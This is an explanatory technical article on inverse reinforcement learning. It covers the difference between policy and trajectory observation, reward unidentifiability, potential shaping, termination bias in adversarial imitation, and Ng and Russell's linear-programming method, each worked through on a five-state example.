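# Inverse reinforcement learning from a known policy and from sampled trajectories: what each kind of algorithm needs as input

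## The problem and its two possible inputs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Writing down the reward can be the hard part. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, give the example of a car merging into a congested freeway. A designer might award a point whenever the car brings its speed closer to that of the car it must follow. That rule leaves out how much room to keep in front and behind, and the designer must weight each added consideration against the others. But recordings of drivers merging already exist, and IRL tries to infer the reward from them.

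Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper for the Conference on Computational Learning Theory. According to Arora and Doshi, he thought it might yield computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify by hand. They also credit him with the point that a reward carries over to new circumstances better than copied behaviour does. A slight change in the surroundings can make a copied rule useless, but the goal behind it usually still applies, and an agent that knows the goal can make a new plan to reach it.

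### States, rewards and values

Most IRL methods describe the expert (the agent under observation) and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as a minimal set of variables that, together with future inputs, determines the system's future regardless of how the system reached that state. In a Markov decision process, the state and the action determine only the probabilities of what happens next. These probabilities are called the dynamics and written $P(s'|s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

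The reward $R(s)$ is a number that the agent receives at each step it spends in state $s$. Some papers define the reward on a state and an action, $R(s,a)$, or on a whole transition, $R(s,a,s')$. This choice matters more in IRL than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because it determines how many unknown numbers the learner has to find. The last component is the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less.

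This example has five states, A to E. The agent starts in A, where it can go left to B or right to C. From C it can go to D or E. B, D and E are absorbing, so an agent that enters one of them stays there and collects its reward at every step. Every move succeeds. The discount factor is 0.9, and the true reward is 1 in B, 0.5 in D and 0 in A, C and E. A learner has five unknowns to find if the reward has the form $R(s)$, and seven if it has the form $R(s,a)$, since A and C offer two actions each and the absorbing states offer one each.

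A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, without rewards, that an agent produced by following a policy.

The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows the policy:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\,\middle|\,s_0=s\right]$$

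The action value $Q$ is the corresponding total for an agent that first takes some particular action $a$ and follows the policy from the next step on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

In the example, an agent in B collects $1+0.9+0.81+\dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so B has a value of 10. The same calculation gives D a value of 5 and E a value of 0. Reaching a state one step later multiplies its value by 0.9, so at C the action value is 4.5 for going to D and 0 for going to E. At A, the action value is 9 for going left and 4.05 for going right, provided the agent then continues to D.

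A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. An equivalent test is whether the policy takes, in every state, an action with the highest $Q$ under that same policy. With two choices at A and two at C, the example has four policies that do not randomise:

| Choice at A | Choice at C | Trajectory from A | Value of A | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | to D | A, B, B, B, … | 9 | 4.5 |
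| left | to E | A, B, B, B, … | 9 | 0 |
| right | to D | A, C, D, D, … | 4.05 | 4.5 |
| right | to E | A, C, E, E, … | 0 | 0 |

The expert follows the policy in the top row, the only optimal one of the four. It goes left at A and would go to D from C, but it never reaches C. Its trajectory is A, B, B, B and so on, so an observer who watches it from A onward never sees what it would choose at C.

### Stating the inverse problem

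In an IRL problem, the learner has the whole Markov decision process except the reward, along with some evidence of how the expert behaves, and must find a reward that explains the behaviour. In the classical version Arora and Doshi describe, the learner can observe every state and knows the dynamics completely.

Whether a reward function explains the expert's behavior depends on how the learner assumes the expert chooses actions. An optimal expert always takes an action with the highest value. A soft-optimal expert takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better actions are more likely, but every action is possible.

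When the expert is optimal, a reward explains the expert's behaviour if that behaviour is optimal under the reward. Many rewards usually meet this test, including a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal. The feasible reward set contains all the rewards that meet it. An IRL algorithm can try to describe the whole set or use a further criterion to pick one reward from it.

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterise all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and then derive three algorithms. The first two take the expert's entire policy as input. One represents the reward as a table with an entry for each of finitely many states. The other represents it as a weighted sum of known functions of the state, so it can handle state spaces too large to tabulate, including infinite ones. The third algorithm takes only a finite set of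 observed trajectories, which Ng and Russell considered a more realistic case.

### Policy observation and trajectory observation

The names for the two kinds of input come from Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under *policy observation* the learner sees the expert's full policy. Under *trajectory observation* it sees only sequences of state-action pairs that the expert generated by acting on that policy. An IRL algorithm built for the full policy is a policy-based method, and one built for recordings is a trajectory-based method. (Reinforcement learning researchers also say "policy-based" of algorithms that improve a policy directly, by policy gradients for instance. That usage has no connection with this one.)

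Amin and Singh regard policy observation as too strong an assumption in many settings, and Arora and Doshi write that obtaining the complete policy is usually infeasible. In their freeway example, datasets of real traffic contain the paths that cars took, but nobody knows what a given driver would do in every situation. The assumption is reasonable when the expert is software, such as a trained controller, that one can place in any state and query. It is also useful in theory, because it separates the ambiguity that remains when the expert's policy is fully known from the ambiguity caused by too little data.

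A policy covers every state, including those the expert never reaches, and if the expert randomises, it gives the exact probability of each action. It contains no information about the dynamics, which the learner must get elsewhere. Trajectories cover only the states the expert visited, and if the expert randomises, the learner can only estimate the action probabilities from counts. Each step also records where an action led, which gives some evidence about the dynamics, but only for actions the expert took.

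The gap at unvisited states follows from the way a policy generates data. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ of $k$ steps is a product of the probability of its starting state, the dynamics and the policy. For a policy that does not change over time it reads:

$$p(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{k-1}P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t|s_t)$$

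This product includes the policy's action probabilities only at states on the trajectory. In the five-state example, an expert who would go from C to D and one who would go from C to E both produce A, B, B, B with probability 1, so even a thousand recordings from A would not distinguish them. They could be distinguished by a single recording that began at C, or by recordings from a version of the example in which the move to the left sometimes failed and the agent ended up at C. How much of the policy the trajectories leave out therefore depends on the starting states and the dynamics as well as the number of recordings.

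Amin and Singh make this precise for an optimal expert by treating a trajectory as a partial policy, defined only on the states it visits. A reward is consistent with the trajectory if some choice of actions in the unvisited states makes the completed policy optimal. It is consistent with a full policy only if that policy is optimal. Every reward consistent with the policy is therefore also consistent with the trajectory, and generally other rewards are consistent with the trajectory too.

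In the example, we get one of the extra rewards by raising the reward in E from 0 to 0.8 and leaving the others unchanged. E is now worth 8, and an agent at A who goes right and then on to E collects $0.9\times0.9\times8=6.48$. Going left still earns more, 9, so the trajectory A, B, B, B is optimal under the altered reward. The expert's policy is not optimal, because at C it chooses D, worth 5, over E, worth 8. A learner given the policy would therefore rule this reward out, while one given only the trajectory would have no grounds to do so.

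The difference matters in practice if the environment changes, which is when Russell expected a reward to be more useful than a copied policy. Suppose that someone closes the way to B. An agent that plans with the altered reward goes right and then to E, where the true reward is 0, while the expert would have gone to D. The trajectory does restrict the possible rewards somewhat. Since the expert preferred B to anything it could reach by going right, neither D nor E can have a much higher reward than B unless C carries a large penalty. But the trajectory gives no information about how D and E compare with each other.

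Having the policy does not help a learner whose definition of a good explanation ignores states the expert never visits. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) mainly study suboptimal experts, but they begin with the standard case of a single optimal one. They summarise the expert's policy by its occupancy measure, the normalised discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. For the expert in the example, this is 0.1 for going left at A, 0.9 for staying in B and 0 for everything else. Their feasible reward set contains the rewards, rescaled to sum to 1, under which no other occupancy measure yields more reward.

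Because C has a frequency of 0, what the expert would do there does not affect the calculation. The reward with 0.8 in E therefore belongs to this set once rescaled, although the expert's policy contradicts it. Amin and Singh require the policy to be optimal in every state, so their definition excludes this reward. The two requirements agree when the expert has some chance of reaching every state. Otherwise, a learner who has the full policy should check which requirement an algorithm enforces, since only optimality in every state uses the policy's actions in states the expert never reaches.

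A soft-optimal expert sometimes goes right at A, so a large enough set of trajectories will include choices at C, though there may be few of them. The policy would give the exact probability that the expert picks D over E, whereas three recorded visits to C leave that probability very uncertain.

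## Why a constant reward makes every policy optimal

Nothing an optimal expert does can contradict a constant reward. Suppose that an agent receives the same amount $c$ at every step, whatever state it is in. Its choices determine which states it visits, but every state pays the same, so they have no effect on how much it collects. If all policies run for equally long, they all earn the same total. In a process that never stops, the total is

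$$c+\gamma c+\gamma^2c+\dots=\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

No policy then has a higher value than another in any state, so every policy is optimal.

In the five-state example, where $\gamma$ is 0.9, a constant reward of $c$ makes every state worth $10c$. An agent in B, D or E stays there and collects $c$ at every step. An agent in A or C collects $c$ and then moves to a state worth $10c$, so its total is $c+0.9\times10c=10c$. The four policies in the earlier table therefore have the same value.

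### The proof in matrix form

The same result has a short proof in matrix notation, which also gives the general test for whether a reward fits a policy. Write the reward as a column vector $R$ with one entry per state. Let $P_a$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ lists the probability of each next state when the agent takes action $a$ in $s$, and let $P_\pi$ be the corresponding matrix for the actions that policy $\pi$ chooses. The values under the policy satisfy $V^\pi=R+\gamma P_\pi V^\pi$, so $V^\pi=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no single switch to another action would lead to better states on average:

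$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action } a$$

The inequality must hold in every row, that is, in every state. Now replace $R$ with the vector $\vec c$, whose entries all equal $c$. Each row of a transition matrix sums to 1, so $P_\pi\vec c=\vec c$ and $P_a\vec c=\vec c$. It follows that $(I-\gamma P_\pi)\vec c=(1-\gamma)\vec c$, and therefore

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\vec c=\frac{(P_\pi-P_a)\,\vec c}{1-\gamma}=\frac{\vec c-\vec c}{1-\gamma}=0$$

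Amin and Singh derive the same identity differently. They call the left-hand side $v$, expand the inverse, and find that $v=\gamma v$. Since $\gamma$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, $v$ must be zero.

For state A in the example, the row of $P_\pi-P_a$ that compares left with right subtracts the value of C from the value of B. Under the true reward, this gives $10-4.5=5.5$, so going left is strictly better. Under a constant reward $c$, it gives $10c-10c=0$. A constant reward passes the test only with equality, and does so in every state and for every policy.

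This is why more data does not help. An observation can rule out a reward only if the expert takes an action that is not optimal under it, and a constant reward leaves no such action to take. Further recordings would not exclude it, and neither would the expert's full policy or, as Amin and Singh note, its behaviour in any number of other environments. (For a soft-optimal expert, adding a constant to all the action values still changes nothing, as Kang (2026) notes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, but an entirely constant reward implies evenly random choices if every state offers the same actions, and recordings can contradict that.)

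### Three causes of ambiguity

Amin and Singh trace the ambiguity of IRL to three causes. The first is the constant reward, which they call trivial. The second is that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change which policies are optimal. The third is that the observed behaviour may be optimal under two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. They call the first two *representational* unidentifiability and the third *experimental* unidentifiability.

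Multiplying every reward by a positive constant $\alpha$ and adding the same constant to each doesn't change which policies are optimal. The optimality test is linear in the reward and gives zero for a constant reward, so putting $\alpha R+\vec c$ into it gives $\alpha$ times the old result, with the same signs. In the example, doubling every reward and adding 5 raises the value of going left at A from 9 to 68 and the value of going right and then to D from 4.05 to 58.1. The gap doubles from 4.95 to 9.9, and left is still the better choice.

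Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment built on the same states, whatever the actions, dynamics and discount factor. For rewards of the form $R(s)$, they prove that scaling and shifting are the only changes that preserve equivalence. Every non-constant reward therefore has an equivalent standard version whose lowest value is 0 and highest is 1. For example, the standard version of (1, 2, 3, 4) is (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

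The constant reward is not equivalent to the expert's true reward in this sense. Turning the true reward into a constant would require scaling it by zero, which would erase all of the expert's preferences. Both rewards fit the expert's behavior, but the constant reward would fit any other behavior equally well.

Experimental ambiguity is more serious, because the candidate rewards can lead to different predictions about what the expert would do next. If the reward in D is raised from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example and the other rewards stay the same, going right and then to D is worth 6.48 from A, still less than 9, and D is still better than E at C. The expert's full policy is therefore optimal under both rewards. Both run from 0 to 1, so they are not the same reward in different units. They would favor different choices if the agent could choose at C between D for certain and a gamble with a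 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of E. The gamble is better than D when D's reward is 0.5, but worse when it is 0.8. Observing the expert in a suitably changed environment can distinguish between such rewards, but no environment can rule out the constant reward.

Amin and Singh therefore count an algorithm as successful if it finds a reward equivalent to the true one whenever the true reward is not constant, and they accept any answer when it is. They allow this exception because an agent with no preferences may act in any way, including exactly as an agent with a definite goal would. An algorithm that always identified the indifferent agent correctly would have to report a constant reward for that behaviour, and would then be wrong about the agent with the goal. The definition is reasonable if there is independent reason to believe that the expert is pursuing something, which Amin and Singh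 say is usually true in practice. But it also means that a successful algorithm may attribute a goal to an agent that has none.

### Potential shaping

If the reward may depend on the whole transition, $R(s,a,s')$, there is a much larger family of changes that make no difference to the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied them for ordinary reinforcement learning, where designers add extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add to the reward of every step

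$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Along a trajectory, the potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels against the potential it loses on leaving:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the starting state's potential remains, and the agent's choices cannot affect it. Every action value in state $s$ falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of actions in that state is unchanged. Klassen (2016) points out in slides on the paper that this holds for any policy's values, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

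The slides also give an example of an extra reward that does not have this form. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning the bonus on every lap. If the bonus had been a difference of potentials, riding away would have cancelled it.

Because of shaping, a reward in IRL can look nothing like the true one and fit equally well. In the five-state example, let $\Phi$ equal the best achievable value of each state: 9, 10, 4.5, 5 and 0 for A to E. Adding $F$ to the true reward gives a reward of 0 for every move the expert's policy makes, $-4.95$ for going right at A and $-4.5$ for going from C to E. Staying in B, D or E gives a reward of 0, although the true rewards there are 1, 0.5 and 0. Someone who wants to know which states the expert values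 could easily misread this result.

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward is the special case of potential shaping in which $\Phi$ equals $-c/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere. Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from positive scaling, only potential shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. In a single known task, other changes can preserve them too, such as penalising an action that was already suboptimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

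### When episodes can end early

The proof for the constant reward assumed that all policies run for equally long. In many tasks they do not, because a robot's episode may end when it falls over or when it finishes the job. If an episode lasts $T$ steps and pays nothing afterwards, a constant reward adds up to

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted return is $c$ for an episode of one step, about $6.5c$ for ten steps and almost $10c$ for a hundred. Policies that keep the episode going therefore have higher returns if $c$ is positive, and policies that end it have higher returns if $c$ is negative. In the matrix version, the end of the episode is another absorbing state with a reward of 0, so the reward vector is no longer constant and the identity does not apply.

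Suppose the five-state example ends as soon as the agent enters B. With a constant reward of 1, going left earns 1 in total and going right earns 10, so the expert's choice to go left at A becomes a mistake. With a constant reward of $-1$, the totals are $-1$ and $-10$, so going left becomes the only correct choice. In potential shaping, if counting stops at the end of an episode, $\Phi$ must be zero there, or the total will depend on where and when the episode ends. The potential that corresponds to a constant shift is not zero there.

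Reward designers use this effect deliberately. *HuMBLE* (2026), a paper on learning locomotion from human motion, includes a constant positive "survival" reward at each step to discourage the policy from ending episodes too soon. In IRL, the formula that turns a learned quantity into a reward can introduce the same effect without the designer intending it.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this problem in adversarial imitation. In these methods, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner earns reward for pairs that look like the expert's. Let $D$ be the probability that a pair came from the expert. A common reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive, while another, $\log D$, is always negative. Because the algorithms implicitly assigned zero reward after an episode ended,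 the positive reward favoured longer episodes and the negative reward favoured shorter ones, even before any learning had taken place.

Their example has a start state, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes straight through, while a learner might return once from the middle to the start before finishing. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no reward for the step back, the direct route has a higher return than the detour only if the reward for the first move is below about 2% of the reward for the last. The first move makes up half of both the expert's and the learner's moves, while the last makes up half of the expert's and a quarter of the learner's. The best possible discriminator therefore gives $D=1/2$ for the first move and $D=2/3$ for the last. Under the positive formula, the reward for the first move is then about 63% of the reward for the last, so the detour has the higher return.

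They also tested a discriminator that had learned nothing and output 0.5 for every pair, which amounts to a constant positive reward. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on this kind of task is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has recovered the expert's reward. On a robot-arm task that needed to be finished quickly, the positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

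To fix this, they also learned a reward for the state after an episode ends. They added a marked absorbing state to the recordings so that the discriminator could learn whether ending there was typical of the expert. Every episode then formally lasts forever, so adding a constant to the reward of every state, including the absorbing one, again doesn't change which policies are optimal.

Recent work often corrects the offset instead. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative but usually has a negative average because the discriminator is usually right. Simulated drivers then tend to crash or leave the road early to avoid further penalties. Earlier work added 5 to the reward, but the effect of a fixed offset depends on the discriminator's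 accuracy. The 2025 paper adjusts the offset in every training round to keep the average reward at a chosen target.

On one of their two datasets, this change reduced an existing model's collision rate from 1.38% to 0.70%, while the average error in vehicles' final positions rose from 8.51 to 9.05 metres. On the other, the rate of collisions between vehicles fell from 1.09% to 0.67% and the position error barely changed. Raising the target made driving safer, but beyond a certain point it also made it less like that of the recorded drivers. The best target was 33 for one dataset and 9 for the other, so the offset is a setting the designer tunes rather than something the drivers value.

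Tasks that end in success need the opposite correction. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes robot-manipulation agents that delay completing the task because each extra step earns a positive learned reward. The paper puts an upper bound on the reward and subtracts that bound, so no step earns a positive reward. Both corrections require the designer to know in advance whether the expert would want the episode to end, whereas an algorithm that learns a reward for the absorbing state gets this information from the demonstrations.

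### Rating the expert above an alternative

When episodes do not end early, no such knowledge is needed, but the constant reward still satisfies every condition for optimality. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver given only those conditions may return a constant reward, depending on its objective and how it breaks ties. To avoid this, the expert must score strictly higher than some alternative under the learned reward.

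Kim and colleagues use a baseline policy that they know or assume to be much worse than the expert, and select the reward that maximises the gap between the two policies' values. In the example, under the true reward, a policy that chooses at random in A and C has a value of about 5.51 from A, while the expert's value is 9. Under a constant reward $c$, both have a value of $10c$, so the gap is zero. Doubling a reward also doubles the gap, so the gaps are comparable only because Kim and colleagues rescale all rewards to the same total.

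An algorithm that has the full policy can compare the expert's action in each state with the other actions available there. If it has only trajectories, it has to compare the expert's recorded behaviour with that of other policies.

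## Optimal expert, policy known: a linear program

Ng and Russell's algorithm for a finite set of states compares the expert's action with the alternatives in every state, and looks for the reward under which the expert's choices win by the largest total amount. It assumes that the expert always acts optimally and never randomises. Its inputs are:

- the expert's action in every state, including states the expert never reaches
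- the full dynamics, including those of actions the expert never takes
- the discount factor $\gamma$
- a bound $R_{\max}$ on the absolute value of the reward in any state

The user also chooses the weight $\lambda$ of a penalty on large rewards.

The algorithm needs the dynamics of actions the expert never takes because it has to compare the expert's choices with the alternatives. In the five-state example, its input must specify that going right at A leads to C. It also needs the discount factor, because whether a policy is optimal for a given reward can depend on it. Take a reward of 0.95 in B, 1 in D and 0 elsewhere. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, B is worth 9.5 and C is worth 9, so this reward fits an expert that goes left at A. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, B is worth 95 and C is worth 99, so the expert should have gone right.

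### From the Bellman equations to a set of inequalities

The derivation starts from the Bellman equation $V^\pi=R+\gamma P_\pi V^\pi$ and its solution $V^\pi=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$, which both appear in the proof for the constant reward. The inverse exists whenever $\gamma$ is below 1, and it equals $I+\gamma P_\pi+\gamma^2P_\pi^2+\dots$. Its entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is therefore the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ by an expert that starts in $s$. In the example, the row for C has 1 in the column for C and 9 in the column for D, so the value of C is $R_C+9R_D$.

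The policy is optimal if the expert's action in every state has an action value at least as high as that of any other action $a$:

$$R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,\pi(s))V^\pi(s')\ \ge\ R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V^\pi(s')$$

The rest of the proof is short, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, shows. The reward depends only on the state, so $R(s)$ appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing by $\gamma$ leaves $P_\pi V^\pi\ge P_aV^\pi$. Substituting the expression for $V^\pi$ then gives Ng and Russell's theorem, which is the test applied earlier to the constant reward. It states that $\pi$ is optimal if and only if

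$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action } a$$

The test may look too weak. It considers an agent that departs from the expert's policy once and then returns to it, while a rival policy $\pi'$ might differ in many states at once. But if no single departure helps, then

$$V^\pi\ \ge\ R+\gamma P_{\pi'}V^\pi$$

We can apply this inequality repeatedly to the $V^\pi$ on its right-hand side. Each round adds one more step of the rewards that $\pi'$ would collect and multiplies the remaining $V^\pi$ term by another factor of $\gamma$. In the limit the right-hand side becomes $V^{\pi'}$, so the expert's policy is at least as good as $\pi'$ in every state. Conversely, if the inequality fails for some action in some state, switching to that action raises the state's value, so the expert's policy was not optimal. The feasible reward set, which contains every reward under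 which the expert's policy is optimal, is therefore exactly the set of rewards that satisfy the inequalities.

In the example, B, D and E offer no choice, which leaves one inequality for A and one for C:

$$10R_B\ \ge\ R_C+9R_D\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_D\ \ge\ R_E$$

The reward in A does not appear in either condition, because an agent collects it before its first choice takes effect and can never return to A. The true reward satisfies both conditions. The reward with 0.8 in E and 0.5 in D, which fitted the trajectory A, B, B, B, violates the condition for C.

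Each condition is linear in $R$. Amin and Singh point out that the conditions, together with upper and lower bounds on the rewards, define a convex polytope, a flat-sided region in which any average of two feasible rewards is also feasible. Linear programming can search it efficiently, even when it has thousands of dimensions.

How much the region contains besides constant rewards depends on the policy. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three cases. In the most favourable one, which includes the five-state example, some reward makes every expert action strictly better than every alternative. In the borderline case, non-constant rewards fit, but each leaves at least one tie. In the remaining case, only constant rewards fit. Komanduru and Honorio describe this case as having no non-zero solution, which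 is less accurate because a constant reward always passes the test.

An expert that keeps moving between rooms X and Y, when it could stay in either, is an example of the last case. Leaving X is optimal only if Y is worth at least as much, and leaving Y is optimal only if X is worth at least as much, so the two rooms must have the same value and the same reward. No single reward on the two rooms can express that the expert alternates between two goals, though a person watching might describe it that way.

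### Choosing one reward

Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one excludes only the zero reward itself and still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero, as Vaidyanath explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of Ng and Russell's paper. For instance, the true reward divided by a million still ranks all the actions correctly.

Ng and Russell instead look for the reward that separates the expert's actions most clearly from the alternatives. Let $P_\pi(s)$ and $P_a(s)$ be the rows of the transition matrices for state $s$. Their program is to maximise

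$$\sum_s\ \min_{a\ne\pi(s)}\big(P_\pi(s)-P_a(s)\big)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ -\ \lambda\sum_s|R(s)|$$

over all rewards that satisfy the theorem's inequalities and have $|R(s)|\le R_{\max}$ in every state.

The minimum selects the next-best action in each state, and the expression after it is the margin by which the expert's action beats that alternative. (The difference in action values is $\gamma$ times this margin, but leaving out the factor only changes the scale of $\lambda$.) Doubling a reward doubles all its margins, so the total could grow without limit if the rewards were not bounded. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, observe that the size of the bound sets the scale of the solution but does not affect which states receive a non-zero reward.

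The penalty subtracts $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute rewards. It favours rewards that are zero in most states, on the view that simpler explanations of behaviour are better.

Two extra variables per state make the program linear by replacing the minimums and absolute values. The first, $t_s$, must not exceed the margin over any alternative action in state $s$. The second, $u_s$, must be at least as large as both $R(s)$ and $-R(s)$. Maximising the sum of the $t_s$ minus $\lambda$ times the sum of the $u_s$ pushes each $t_s$ up to the smallest margin and each $u_s$ down to $|R(s)|$. Zhu and colleagues use the same technique for the margins and give a short program for CVXPY, a Python package for convex optimisation. The user supplies the transition matrices, the discount factor, the bound and $\lambda$.

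Comparing single actions also keeps the problem small. With 25 states and 4 actions, there are 75 comparisons, while there are $4^{25}$, or about $10^{15}$, deterministic policies. The lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from a course on Markov decision processes, instead maximises the gap between the expert's policy and the next-best policy, and notes that the number of constraints can then be exponential. Comparing whole policies from one starting state can also miss differences that comparing single actions would reveal. In the five-state example, the policy that goes left at A but would go from C to E earns exactly as much from A as the expert does, so the gap to the next-best policy cannot exceed zero under any reward.

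### The solution for the five-state example

Set $R_{\max}$ to 1. The margin at A is the value of B minus the value of C, or $10R_B-R_C-9R_D$. The margin at C is the value of D minus the value of E, or $10R_D-10R_E$. Adding them and subtracting the penalty gives the objective:

$$10R_B-R_C+R_D-10R_E-\lambda\big(|R_A|+|R_B|+|R_C|+|R_D|+|R_E|\big)$$

The coefficient of $R_D$ is only 1 because raising the reward in D by 1 adds 10 to the margin at C but subtracts 9 from the margin at A, where it makes going right more attractive.

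If we ignore the theorem's inequalities for a moment, we can choose each reward separately. Moving a reward away from zero is worthwhile only if its coefficient, ignoring the sign, is larger than $\lambda$. If it is, the reward should go all the way to 1 or $-1$. The resulting solutions also satisfy the inequalities, so they solve the full program:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Margin at A | Margin at C |
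|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 20 |
| $\lambda$ between 1 and 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 10 | 10 |
| $\lambda$ above 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 5 |

When $\lambda = 0$, the reward in A can take any value within the bounds. When $\lambda = 1$ or $\lambda = 10$, the rewards in the two neighbouring rows tie, as do all the rewards between them.

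With a small penalty, the solution gives B and D the same reward. An agent with this reward still goes left at A, but only because D is a step further away and the route passes through C, which has a reward of −1. With a larger penalty, only B and E keep a non-zero reward. Once $\lambda$ passes 10, no non-zero reward produces enough margin to offset its penalty, so the solver returns zero everywhere, which is the degenerate reward that the margin was supposed to exclude.

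Zhu and colleagues prove that such a critical value exists for every problem of this kind and give a formula for it. When each state has at most one alternative action, as here, the critical value is the largest absolute value of any coefficient in the total margin, which is 10 in this example. They suggest using bisection to find a $\lambda$ just below the critical value, which should yield the simplest nonzero reward. In the example, this would return the reward with 1 in B and $-1$ in E.

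The solution jumps to zero at the critical value of $\lambda$ instead of shrinking gradually. Scaling a reward scales its margins and its penalty by the same factor, so a reward with a positive score scores higher when scaled up to the bound. Vaidyanath describes the jump as a phase transition. A user who sets $\lambda$ slightly too high therefore gets no warning, and should check that the result is not zero everywhere.

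### Large state spaces

Ng and Russell's second algorithm, for state spaces too large to tabulate, gives each of $d$ known functions of the state, called features, a weight $\alpha_i$ and adds them up:

$$R(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\alpha_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

The learner now has to find only the $d$ weights. Expected totals add, so the value of a state under the expert's policy is a sum with the same weights, $V^\pi=\alpha_1V_1^\pi+\dots+\alpha_dV_d^\pi$, where $V_i^\pi$ is the value the policy would have if $\phi_i$ were the reward. The learner can compute each $V_i^\pi$ without knowing the weights. The optimality condition compares the expected value of the next state under the expert's action with its expected value under each alternative, and remains linear in the weights.

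There is one such condition for every state, which may mean infinitely many. Ng and Russell therefore impose them only on a large finite sample of states. The features may also be too crude to represent any useful reward that fits the expert, in which case strict conditions might leave only the zero reward. So they allow violations but count them double. If $x$ is the margin over the next-best action in a sampled state, the program maximises the sum of

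$$p(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ 2x & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

with a bound on the size of the weights. Since $p(x)$ is the smaller of $x$ and $2x$, this is still a linear program.

Suppose the five-state example has a single feature, equal to 1 in B, 0.25 in E and 0 elsewhere, with one weight $\alpha$ between $-1$ and 1. The margin at A is then $10\alpha$ and the margin at C is $-2.5\alpha$, so any non-zero weight gets one of the expert's choices wrong. Negative margins count double, so for a positive weight the objective is $10\alpha-5\alpha=5\alpha$, and the program sets $\alpha$ to 1. It chooses this reward even though the expert should then go from C to E, because the gain at A is more than twice the loss at C. If the feature equals 0.75 in E instead, the margin at C is $-7.5\alpha$, which counts as $-15\alpha$ for a positive weight. The best weight is then 0, so the program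 can still produce the degenerate reward, even without a penalty on the size of the rewards.

The factor of 2 has no derivation, and a different factor would change when the program gives up. A related version in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires each expert action to beat the alternatives by a margin of 1, relaxed by a slack variable for each state and alternative action. The user sets a separate constant for this trade-off, and the program is quadratic.

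### The grid and mountain-car experiments

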